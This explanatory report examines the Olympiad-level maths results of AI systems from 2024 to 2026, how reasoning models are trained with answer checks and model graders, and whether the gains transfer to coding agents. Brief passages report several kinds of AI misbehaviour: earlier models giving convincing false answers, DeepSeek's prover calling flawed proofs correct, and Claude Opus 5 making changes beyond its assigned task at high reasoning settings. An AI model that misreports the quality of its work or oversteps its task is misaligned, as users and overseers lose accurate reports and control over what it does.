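# Whether Olympiad-level mathematical reasoning in AI transfers to software engineering and other hard-to-verify tasks

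## The Olympiad results of 2024 to 2026 and how reasoning models are trained

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students write full proofs for six hard problems. AI developers use the same problems to test how well their systems reason. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported scores that would have earned a student a gold medal, and OpenAI credited general-purpose methods rather than training aimed at the contest. If that is right, the results are also relevant to AI's abilities outside mathematics. Researchers use the term "transfer" for cases where training or progress on one kind of task improves performance on another. Forecasters have disagreed about whether the gains behind these scores would transfer to software engineering, which matters because much of AI research is software work.

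### The contest and its marking

Contestants face three problems on each of two days and have four and a half hours a day. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and each is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42. About 8% of contestants receive a gold medal, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of its 2025 result, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). The gold threshold varies with the difficulty of the paper. It was 35 points in 2025, or five complete solutions, and 29 in 2026. In 2026, 666 students in 117 teams competed, according to *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (MAA, 2026), from the association that organises the American team. Seven students scored 42, and the median was 16.

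Unlike most mathematics tests for AI, the IMO requires proofs. In the AIME, an American contest that developers also use as a benchmark, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a program can mark it by comparing two numbers. An IMO solution is an argument that can run to several pages. An easy problem of the same type is to find the largest number of knights that can stand on a chessboard so that none attacks another. A good guesser finds the answer, 32, in a minute, but a proof must show both that 32 knights can be placed and that 33 cannot. Placing a knight on every white square shows that 32 is possible, since a knight always moves to a square of the other colour. To show that 33 is impossible, one can, for instance, divide the board into 32 pairs of squares a knight's move apart, so that each pair has room for only one knight.

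Someone therefore has to read the whole argument. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes the standard as rigour without logical errors or missing conditions. Graders can differ over whether a gap is serious, so it matters who marked each of the AI results.

### Silver, gold and full marks

In 2024 Google DeepMind ran two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's IMO problems. They solved four of the six for 28 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The systems then needed two to three days of computation. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers scored the solutions under the IMO's rules, but a computer had already verified the proofs written in Lean.

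A year later the company instead used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Google's general language model. It read the official problem statements and wrote proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit, solving five problems for 35 points. IMO coordinators graded the solutions by the criteria they apply to students, but Luong and Lockhart note that the coordinators did not review the system or the process that produced the solutions.

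OpenAI did not enter the 2025 Olympiad. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that the company ran an experimental model on the problems itself, in two 4.5-hour sessions without internet or other tools, and announced the same score of 35 before Google did. Only 67 of that year's 630 students won gold. Three former IMO medallists independently marked each of OpenAI's proofs, and all three had to agree on a score for it to count. The result is therefore self-reported, although OpenAI published the proofs for anyone to check. Public information about how both models were trained comes only from their developers.

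In July 2026, Huawei's system Celia and dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), each scored the full 42 marks on the IMO problems. According to the companies' statements in The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), they received the problems after the students had finished, worked to a time limit, and submitted their solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) adds that the rules barred people from giving hints, editing answers or choosing among several solutions. The software was still allowed to choose among solutions itself. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) points out that Xiaohongshu's score belongs to a branch of its model running in a purpose-built harness, the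 program that feeds a model prompts and runs its tools. That system, which people do not get when they download the published model, had the model write proofs, evaluate them and improve them over repeated rounds.

The evidence for the American models' perfect scores is weaker. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, ran the 2026 problems through OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and a system from the start-up Axiom Math. He reported 42 points for all four. According to the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul (2026), the graders were AI agents built on Claude, the same model family as one of the contestants. Few other reports mentioned this. A second unofficial test gives the scores some support. Cline, which makes a coding agent, ran eight models on the same problems and had the proofs graded blind (*DeepSeek wins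 IMO Gold on 12 cents*). Two AI judges scored the proofs and a third settled disagreements, according to Plushcap's summary of the test, also titled *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*. GPT-5.6 Sol again got 42 and Claude Fable 5 got 41.

Anthropic checked its next model, Claude Opus 5, more thoroughly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes four independent attempts at each of the six problems, without tools or a harness. A panel of three AI models, one of them Google's, compared each proof with a marking scheme and accepted it only if all three agreed. The panel accepted all 24 proofs. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, which Anthropic had specified in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7. Anthropic was still testing its own product, but the human marks agreed with the panel's, so lenient AI grading is unlikely to explain the score. By the summer of 2026, the contest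 could no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers then train it further, using methods that include supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model learns to imitate example solutions written by people or other models. In RL, the model instead produces its own attempts, and training adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. A reward computed by a program is called a verifiable reward.

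Suppose the training problem is to find the last digit of 7 to the power of 100. The developer has stored the answer, which is 1, and has the model try four times:

- Attempt A notes that the last digits of the powers of 7 run 7, 9, 3, 1 and then repeat. Since 100 is a multiple of 4, it answers 1.
- Attempt B takes the cycle to be 7, 9, 3 and answers 7.
- Attempt C states that every odd number raised to the power of 100 ends in 1, and answers 1.
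- Attempt D loses its way and answers 3.

A program compares each final answer with the stored one and assigns a reward of 1 or 0. The rewards here are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.5. In a common form of the method, each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, so A and C get +0.5 and B and D get −0.5. (GRPO, a widely used version, also divides by the spread of the rewards.) The training step then changes the model's weights so that the words of A and C become slightly more probable and those of B and D slightly less. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the useful problems are those it solves only some of the time.

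Developers repeat this over a great many problems. Habits that raise the success rate become more frequent, such as checking a step or abandoning an approach that is not working, even if no example demonstrated them. These habits are the obvious candidates for transfer because they are not specific to mathematics.

Attempt C shows the weakness of the method. Its rule is false, because every power of 5 ends in 5, yet it earned the same reward as A because the program checked only the answer. IMO marks depend on the argument, and a program can't check an argument in ordinary language by comparing it with a stored value, so training on such proofs requires a person or another model to grade them.

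In coding, tests supply the verifiable reward. For example, a calendar program might wrongly reject 29 February in leap years. The developer gives the model the code and a description of the fault, but withholds a few tests that check whether the program accepts 29 February 2024, rejects 29 February 2023, and still does everything it did correctly before. The model edits the code, a machine runs the tests, and the reward is 1 if they all pass. An edit that makes the program accept the date in every year fails the 2023 test and earns 0. The remaining arithmetic is the same as in the powers of 7 example.

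The tests have gaps, too. An edit that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year passes them all, although it is wrong for 1900. An edit that copies the correct rule into six places also passes, although the next programmer will have to find and change each copy. A passing test suite is good evidence that code works in the cases tested, but much weaker evidence that it works in other cases or is easy to maintain.

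### Spending computation on the answer

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses when answering a question, rather than during training. The model can use it to produce a longer chain of reasoning or to make many attempts, from which one is selected. Making more attempts raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.2, that chance is 59% for four attempts and 97% for sixteen.

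Generating many attempts helps only if the good ones can be identified. Where tests exist, a program can run them and discard the attempts that fail, but finding the sound proof in a batch of sixteen takes a person or system that can judge proofs. The Olympiad systems handled this in different ways. Deep Think explored several solutions in parallel and combined them before it answered. Xiaohongshu's harness looped through writing, checking and repair. Claude Opus 5 had only a long stretch of reasoning, of up to 256,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Selection also helps ordinary public models. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* cites a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, released before the 2025 contest, solved one of the contest's problems outright when it could pick the best of four attempts.

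A score therefore means little unless the test conditions are known. In Cline's test, DeepSeek V4 Flash reached gold with 30 points for 12 cents, while Claude Fable 5's best run cost about 17 dollars. Neither result shows how the same model would score with a hundred times the budget, or a hundredth of it.

### Coding agents and how people measure them

An IMO problem is stated in full on one page, but most software work requires a model to act as well as reason because it isn't given everything it needs at the start. In agentic coding, a model reads files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step, perhaps hundreds of times. It may have to find which of a thousand files contains the fault before it can start on a repair.

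The standard benchmarks for this belong to the SWE-bench family. Each task gives the model a real code repository and a description of a problem reported by its users or developers. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check the change, much as in the calendar example. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that human engineers confirmed to be solvable. SWE-bench Pro is harder. Its tasks come from actively maintained repositories and require larger changes across several files, and its makers took more care to keep the solutions out of models' training data. Claude Opus 5 scored 79.2% on Pro and 96.0% on Verified, which leaves little room for Verified to show further progress.

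The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, estimates how large a job a model can take on, which a benchmark percentage does not show. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is *h*, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. With *h* at two hours and *b* at 1, the model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

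Time horizons are measured by how long tasks take humans. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, and may also fail many tasks that a person would do in ten minutes. Alexander Wei, the OpenAI researcher who announced the 2025 result, used a similar phrase more loosely when he put the "reasoning time horizon" of IMO problems at about 100 minutes for top humans. His figure is an estimate of how long the problems take, not a value from a fitted curve, so it can't be compared directly with METR's numbers.

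### Two questions about transfer

Whether the medals carry over to "real work" involves two separate questions. The first is about subject matter, namely whether gains in mathematics extend to software engineering. The second is about feedback, namely whether those gains extend to hard-to-verify tasks. These are tasks whose results no quick automatic check can judge reliably, such as a written proof, a research plan or the quality of a code design.

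A machine can check whether a software repair passes its tests, but not whether a maintainer would want the repair in the project. Some benchmarks now try to score that as well. FrontierCode, a set of 150 tasks from the company Cognition, combines hidden tests with a list of quality criteria, some of which an AI model grades. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did worse on it at the highest reasoning settings than at medium. At the highest settings, the model made changes beyond the task, and the grader marked them down even where they might have improved the code. A short instruction to stay within the task recovered most of the loss.

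The two questions can have different answers. If RL on numerical answers in mathematics raised a model's score on SWE-bench, that would be transfer from mathematics to software. It would not show whether the model had improved at work that only a reader can judge, because a program can check both the numerical answers and the SWE-bench results. Conversely, a new method of training on proofs might make a model better at hard-to-verify work, such as judging research plans and code designs, but no better at finding a fault in an unfamiliar repository.

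## Three readings of the 2025 gold medals

OpenAI's researchers presented their 2025 result as progress on hard-to-verify work in general, demonstrated first in mathematics. On this general-advance reading, the same methods should in time improve coding agents and much else. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a weak-transfer reading. He argued that better methods for hard-to-verify tasks would do little for agentic coding, even if they worked as OpenAI described. Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI gave a little-news reading, as he thought the medals showed little new capability of any kind. The positions overlap more than these labels suggest. Greenblatt took back part of his argument after another forecaster objected, and Burnham was interested in how reliable the proofs were, although he found the mathematics unremarkable.

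### OpenAI's case for a general advance

The software developer Willison (2025) reproduced the posts in which Wei and his colleague Noam Brown announced the result in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Wei credited advances in "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and in test-time compute, and denied having used a narrow, task-specific method. Brown contrasted the result with earlier AI systems for Go, Dota, poker and Diplomacy, some of which he had worked on. He said researchers spent years on those systems, which could do little else. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, he said that AI now advances too quickly for a single-use system to be worth years of effort.

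The team disclosed little about how its method worked. The model thought for hours, whereas o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had thought for seconds. It also used a lot of parallel computation, with what Brown called a multi-agent component. But the team's early excitement was about the training. Wei said that earlier RL had mostly relied on verifiable rewards, and that his group was now seeing improvement on tasks without them. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the core team, listed the ability "to grade outputs that aren't single answers" among the reasons for the success. That implies a grader for whole proofs, presumably another model, but neither she nor Wei explained how the grading worked.

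People could not have done this grading at the scale that RL needs. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said that IMO problems were still too hard for AI to solve in real time. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* quotes his explanation: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." If an expert needed one hour to mark a proof, which is less than Brown's estimate, a single training pass with eight attempts at each of 10,000 problems would take 80,000 hours to mark, or about forty years of one person's full-time work. The best reason to expect the gains to spread is that OpenAI may have an automatic grader accurate enough to train against, which would remove an obstacle that exists wherever experts can recognise good work and no program can, including in research plans and code designs.

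The team's decision to work in ordinary language fits this account. Lean proofs would have provided a very reliable verifiable reward, but the team chose not to use them. Wei's reason was that informal reasoning applies to much more of the world than people can formalise, and that informal proofs concentrate the difficulties of a much wider set of tasks. Brown expected general models and Lean to work well together, and did not claim that informal methods had overtaken formal ones.

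Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, made the most concrete claims. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), he wrote that the model had received "very little IMO-specific work" and came from continued training of OpenAI's general-purpose base models. He added that a single RL system was behind everything the company had announced that week: the IMO model, ChatGPT agent (which carries out tasks on a computer for its user), and a model that had just come second to a human in a programming contest run by the Japanese company AtCoder. ChatGPT agent came from an earlier version of the system and an older base model.

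The project's small size is also some evidence that most of the method already existed for other purposes. The core team had three people, and their final push for the Olympiad lasted about two months. But this evidence is weak, because the three relied on OpenAI's pre-training, RL and inference staff, and Wei had long been thinking about proofs as a member of a group called MathGen.

The team was also encouraged by the one problem the model failed to solve. After a great deal of computation on problem 6, the model reported that it had no answer. Mathematicians had complained to Brown that earlier models would produce a convincing but false answer instead. Wei thinks the ability to recognise what one doesn't know isn't specific to mathematics. It would also make a coding agent more useful, since its user would know which repairs had failed. But one such admission is weak evidence of how often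 a model will admit failure elsewhere.

When the podcast's host asked whether excellence at competition mathematics makes a model better at everything else, Wei said the team had set out to make RL work better and looked forward to using the techniques in other domains. Hsu called this a hope. OpenAI's researchers claimed to have a reusable method, but did not claim that practice on proofs had already made the model a better programmer. Each new field might need its own training problems and its own way of grading.

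### What "not IMO-specific" leaves open

The claim that a model is not task-specific can mean two things. OpenAI might have trained the model entirely on other material, so that its skill at proofs came from transfer, or it might have applied a general training method to many mathematical proofs. In an online discussion of the announcement, one commenter doubted that OpenAI had won the gold medal without training on proofs. If it had trained on them, the commenter argued, the medal could not show whether the method would work in every field or only in fields that resemble mathematics.

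Mathematics is unusual because people can, in principle, translate any correct proof into a formal language and have a computer check it. Even an informal proof therefore has an exact standard of correctness, which a research plan lacks. The commenter suspected that training had simply given the model something like an internal proof checker. Another participant replied that Brown's "hard-to-verify" need only mean substantially harder to verify than a number or a test result, as proofs are.

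Both points seem right, and Wei's remarks support the first. He told Scientific American that mathematics is a good proving ground because it is fairly objective, and that readers agree about proofs more easily than about poetry. That agreement also makes a grader easier to build and check. Success with proofs is therefore good evidence that RL can work without a stored answer to check against, but only modest evidence that it can work in fields where experts disagree.

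Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, asked how well the results would transfer to other scientific fields. He also asked about the OpenAI model's architecture, training data and cost per problem. The Decoder noted that the company had disclosed none of this.

Google DeepMind disclosed more about how it prepared its model for mathematics. Luong and Lockhart write that the company trained its version of Gemini with new RL techniques that could use more data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. The company also gave the model access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. Deep Think is a general reasoning mode, not a specialist system like AlphaProof, but some of the preparation, such as the IMO hints, would not obviously help a model repair software.

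OpenAI's and Google's models solved the same five problems and scored 35 points, although Google openly prepared its model for mathematics and OpenAI reported doing very little such preparation. We therefore can't tell from the score how general a method is. General methods may have caught up with tailored ones, which would favour OpenAI's account, or neither company may have needed anything new to solve those five problems. Testing each model without its mathematical preparation would help to separate these explanations, but neither announcement included such a test.

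### Two programming contests

AtCoder's contest and a second one in September 2025 are closer to software engineering than the IMO is. In AtCoder's heuristics final, contestants write programs for an optimisation problem too hard to solve perfectly, and a machine scores each program's results. OpenAI's model generated code for nearly ten hours, and only one person beat it.

The September contest was the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), in which university teams have five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's entry solved all 12, according to a statement by the company's Mostafa Rohaninejad quoted in Willison (2025). The best student team solved 11. OpenAI entered GPT-5, which it had released in August, and an experimental reasoning model. Both models wrote solutions, and the experimental one selected which to submit. GPT-5 answered 11 of the problems correctly, and the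 experimental model solved the last and hardest on the ninth submission. Rohaninejad said that OpenAI had not trained any model specifically for the ICPC. The models had no internet access, but they could run their code before submitting it, whereas the IMO model could not test its proofs this way.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the problems. *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025) reports that one of them was an optimisation task that no university team had solved.

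These results support OpenAI's claim of breadth, because closely related systems did well at both proofs and programs within three months. They are much weaker evidence of progress on hard-to-verify tasks, because a machine judges the entries in both contests, and RL already worked well under those conditions. GPT-5's result also weakens the claim. Hsu said that GPT-5 did not contain the advances from the IMO project, yet it solved 11 of the 12 ICPC problems. The new methods can therefore account for at most the twelfth solution and the choice of what to submit. Even that assumes the experimental model at the ICPC was the IMO model or one closely related to it, which Rohaninejad's statement leaves open.

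Agentic coding involves searching through an unfamiliar repository. Programming contests do not test this because their problems, like IMO problems, come with a complete description.

### Would better verification help a coding agent?

Greenblatt started from OpenAI's description of the advance as better performance on hard-to-verify tasks. He argued in an online exchange with other forecasters that even if this improvement extends well beyond proofs, agentic software engineering might not gain much, because difficulty of verification did not appear to be its main obstacle. Developers can already use tests to reward a model for a working repair. If agents trained this way still fail, the cause is probably not verification, and a better grader for proofs won't remove it.

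In a post that Willison (2025) quoted two days after OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Daniel Litt listed what he thought was keeping AI from research mathematics and many other jobs: long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. Of these, only unclear rewards is plainly a problem of verification.

Another participant in the exchange was surprised by Greenblatt's argument and replied that AI systems can obviously improve more easily on tasks that are easy to verify. This person expected agentic software engineering to be among the abilities that benefit, and thought tasks with poor feedback were the likely bottleneck to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Poor feedback might also explain why models did so much better on benchmarks than at helping people with their daily work.

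METR's *Research Update* (2025) provided evidence for that last point within weeks. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of its tasks, but none of the changes that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge.

Greenblatt mostly retracted his comment but kept a conditional version. He wrote that agentic coding could reach a very high level through progress on easily verified tasks alone, and that ability on harder-to-verify tasks might not be the limiting factor unless progress on easily verified tasks was fast.

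A simple calculation shows why the condition matters. Suppose a change is useful only if it passes the tests and a maintainer accepts it. If an agent passes the tests 30% of the time and maintainers accept half of what passes, 15% of its changes are useful. Perfect judgement about what maintainers want would raise this to 30%, while passing the tests every time would raise it to 50%, so improving the pass rate could help more. If the agent already passes the tests 90% of the time and maintainers still accept half, 45% of its changes are useful. Passing every time would then raise this only to 50%, while perfect judgement would raise it to 90%.

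So the same advance in verification could help a strong agent a great deal but a weak one only a little. Greenblatt's argument is less persuasive now than it was in mid-2025, because agents can now often complete very large software tasks that are easy to check, as he found in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

He also stood by his forecast that nobody would notice a jump in performance when the IMO methods reached OpenAI's products. In the exchange he attributed this to general heuristics, and he set out similar reasoning in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025). He argued that AI progress follows fairly steady trends because it is the sum of many separate advances. Each advance can feel like a huge deal to the people who made it, but without a regular supply of them the trend would slow down. He counted perhaps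 two breakthroughs in about twenty years that had massively broken the trend, which were deep learning at substantial scale and, less certainly, the scaling up of generative pre-training (learning to predict text). By this reasoning, a new technique from one company is unlikely to be another such breakthrough.

In the same post, he revised his view of OpenAI's result. He thought the advance was probably real and might help with the parts of software work that tests miss, such as writing clean, readable code. But he expected many improvements in judging natural-language proofs to be of little use for judging agentic coding. A plausible reason is that a proof is complete on the page, while the quality of a code change depends on how it fits with thousands of lines elsewhere.

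Greenblatt guessed, without giving a calculation, that the advance would be worth less than a quarter of a year's progress in agentic software engineering. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he expected METR's time horizon to double about every 170 days. At that rate, a quarter of a year would lengthen a two-hour horizon to just under three hours. As one reason for his guess, he noted that Google DeepMind had matched the score, probably without the same technique, which suggests that the field was already close to gold on that year's problems. He also warned that OpenAI had strong incentives to exaggerate the importance of its result.

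The commenter Vladimir_Nesov was more optimistic. Replying to the copy of Greenblatt (2025) on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, he suggested that the IMO results indicate a minimum for what current AI can achieve in principle on informally graded tasks, and that this minimum was much higher than anything in practical use. Based on how long other companies took to catch up with OpenAI's earlier chatbots, he thought improvements in 2026 and 2027 might narrow that gap. If he was right, the first year after the medals would have looked much the same as it would if transfer were weak.

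The participants in the original exchange also disagreed about long contexts. One thought coding agents were held back partly by "context rot", the tendency of models to use information less well as the text they are working with grows. Because IMO contestants have an hour and a half per problem, this participant expected the gold-medal systems to have made progress on context rot. Greenblatt doubted it. He thought the models had probably written no more than about 100,000 tokens in any single line of reasoning and had combined the results of many such lines. With thirty lines of that length, a system would generate 3 million tokens but never have to keep track of more than 100,000 at once.

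Brown's remarks about parallel computation fit Greenblatt's guess. But Wei told Scientific American that some of the proofs ran five to ten pages without a mistake, at a time when many leading models could not write a coherent five-page report. The AtCoder model's ten hours of coding also suggest some ability to sustain long work. Coding agents face a different difficulty because much of their context consists of other people's files and command output, any of which may be irrelevant. Greenblatt added that his overall view did not depend on this point.

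### An unusual set of problems

Burnham's argument rests on the 2025 problems. Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rates the difficulty of IMO problems on a scale called MOHS. A typical IMO has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The table below combines Chen's ratings with Burnham's assessment, from Epoch AI, of how the two gold-medal models did.

| Problem | Subject | Rating | What the models did |
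|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved it, with a lot of algebra in place of one geometric insight |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved it by laborious working |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved it by the straightforward route that people take |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved it by the straightforward route |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved it by the straightforward route |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Did not find the right answer |

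Chen's ratings go back to 2000. In that time, only one other paper had five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems received a 50. The 2025 paper therefore had no problems in the difficulty range that would have distinguished a moderately stronger model. Solving the first five problems required little that was new, in Burnham's view, and failing on the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

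Earlier systems had already solved problems at least as hard as the five solved for the gold medals. In May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the USAMO, the American national olympiad. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 at the 2024 IMO, so the gold medals did not show that language models had caught up with Google's specialised system from the year before. In the best-of-four test by the evaluation project MathArena, the public model Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles reported a gold-medal score from Gemini 2.5 Pro with a harness and no further training.

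Burnham also read the proofs and found nothing surprising in them. Problem 3 concerns a divisibility condition that holds for every pair of positive integers, so a solver can learn from substituting convenient values. Primes are a natural choice and settle most of the problem. Problem 1 is easy for people because they can see that, in all but the smallest case, one of the lines must run along a side of a triangle of points. Removing that line leaves a smaller version of the same problem. The models proved this step too, but their proofs took paragraphs of algebra.

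Public models scored far below gold under ordinary conditions, which is a difficulty for Burnham's case. The Decoder reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro came top in MathArena's test with only 13 of the 42 points, when a bronze medal required 19. It scored this low even though the procedure generated 32 solutions and selected the best. Prediction markets had put the chance of an AI gold by the end of 2025 below 20%, under slightly stricter criteria, so the gold medals surprised many forecasters. An unusually easy exam may explain part of that surprise, but it can't explain why the experimental models scored 35 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 13, because all the models faced the same problems.

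Burnham acknowledged the gap and attributed it to reliability. The experimental models had one submission per problem and produced five logically complete proofs. He found this interesting because no program can check such proofs, while people have well-developed standards for judging them. The same is true of many other kinds of work, so he considered the result relevant well beyond mathematics.

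For coding agents, a gain in reliability could matter more than the ability to solve harder problems. If a job has 100 steps and a single mistake makes the whole job fail, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 37% of such jobs, while one that is right 99.9% of the time will complete 90%. Agents can often notice and repair their mistakes, so the real difference would be smaller. Even so, a gain in reliability that looked small to a mathematician could be valuable in software if it carried over from mathematics.

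### Where the readings part

Much of the disagreement is about whether OpenAI's method is general. Wei, Brown and Hsu said it was, but they withheld the details others would need to judge that claim. Google's equal score shows that a developer could reach gold with some help from mathematical material. A better test is whether training with a grader also works in fields where experts agree less than mathematicians do. Burnham's analysis is compatible with either result, because a general method can produce unremarkable proofs.

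Whether skill in mathematics transfers to software is a separate question from whether the training method does. Even a method that works only for proofs would help software engineers if practice on proofs made models better at finding faults in code. The IMO, AtCoder and ICPC results can't show whether it does, because developers train their leading models on both mathematics and code. To find out, researchers would need to train a model on mathematics alone and then test it on software.

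Greenblatt and the participant who answered him disagreed about whether verification limits coding agents. After his retraction, they differed largely over what share of failures are errors that tests catch, and how soon that share will fall. If most failures are of this kind, better judgement will help little at first and more as those errors become rarer. Studies of why agents fail can measure the share directly, without information about how OpenAI trained its IMO model.

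The readings imply different expectations about later models. GPT-5's performance could not be used to test them, because it lacked the new methods. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did not plan to release a model with gold-level ability "for many months", according to a statement quoted by a reader on Redwood Research's blog. Tworek thought a release by the end of 2025 was possible. If the general-advance reading is right, agents should have improved on hard-to-verify work once the methods reached products. Greenblatt expected no visible jump, but he estimated the effect at less than three months of ordinary progress, which would be hard to detect among the other changes between models.

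## Training on proofs that no program can verify, and on other work of that kind

OpenAI has not published the method behind its 2025 gold medal, so outsiders can judge how general it might be only from similar methods other groups have described. Several groups have trained models on written proofs, using another model as the grader. Others have used model graders to train on medical advice, science questions and everyday writing, and two researchers trained a model on novels with no grader at all. The approach works well for proofs, but results in other areas are mixed and depend a good deal on who judges the finished work.

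### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learns from graded proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in November 2025, describes in detail how to train a prover that writes proofs in ordinary language and a grader that assesses them without seeing a reference solution. The researchers trained a special grader because models that had learned only from final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws.

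The team collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics, and had an existing DeepSeek model write proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw. During RL, the grader reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds, and gives a score *s′*. If the mathematicians' score was *s*, the reward is 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, so a grader that gives 0.5 to a proof the mathematicians scored 0 gets a reward of 0.5. Because the mathematicians' scores are stored beforehand, a program can compute this reward, which makes it verifiable even though it depends on human judgement.

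This reward has the same weakness as a reward for final answers. A grader that gives a flawed proof 0 because of an imaginary fault gets the same reward as one that finds the real fault. The team therefore had mathematicians score the grader's written analyses too, and used those scores to train a "meta-verifier", a model that checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. On proofs held back from training, the meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the accuracy of the grader's scores for the proofs did not change. New ratings from mathematicians would have been better evidence that the analyses improved, because the grader had been trained to raise the meta-verifier's ratings.

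The prover earns the grader's score for its proof, plus something for assessing its own work. The team added the second part because the prover, when asked to write a proof and evaluate it in one response, tended to call the proof correct even where the grader easily found faults. The full reward is

0.76 × (the grader's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (the quality of the self-assessment).

The self-assessment earns full credit if its score matches the grader's and it describes the faults accurately. If the grader gives a proof 0, a prover that rated the proof 1 earns nothing, while a prover that rated it 0 and described the real fault earns 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns the full 1. The prover is therefore rewarded for reporting a fault, but much more for repairing it.

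Shao and colleagues found that when DeepSeek's finished model could not fully solve a contest problem, it usually identified real faults in its own proof. OpenAI's model likewise reported that it had no answer to problem 6 of the 2025 Olympiad. DeepSeek's training method is one way to produce this behaviour, but OpenAI may have used another.

As the prover improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to spot, and the grader needs new training examples. Mathematicians first labelled these with the grader's help, but the team later automated the work. The grader analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes on every fault it reports. If the vote upholds enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof gets a score of 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced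 human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the team found in quality checks that the labels agreed well with expert judgement.

### Contest results and two successors

For the contests, the model wrote 64 proofs for each problem, analysed each proof 64 times, and revised the best over as many as 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians then marked the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. It also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems with a single attempt at each proof. That comparison is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own grader marked it, and training had fitted the prover to that grader's standards.

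All the contest problems had been public for months when DeepSeek published its results. NVIDIA's system was tested on new problems at the 2026 Olympiad, as Moshkov, Ge and colleagues report in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). It scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold threshold, and official IMO graders marked every proof. NVIDIA trained one version of its general model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with SFT on proofs, critiques and revisions, and another with RL. The RL reward largely followed DeepSeek's but left out the self-assessment. A developer can therefore reach gold without that part of the reward, at least if it has separate graders to check the proofs.

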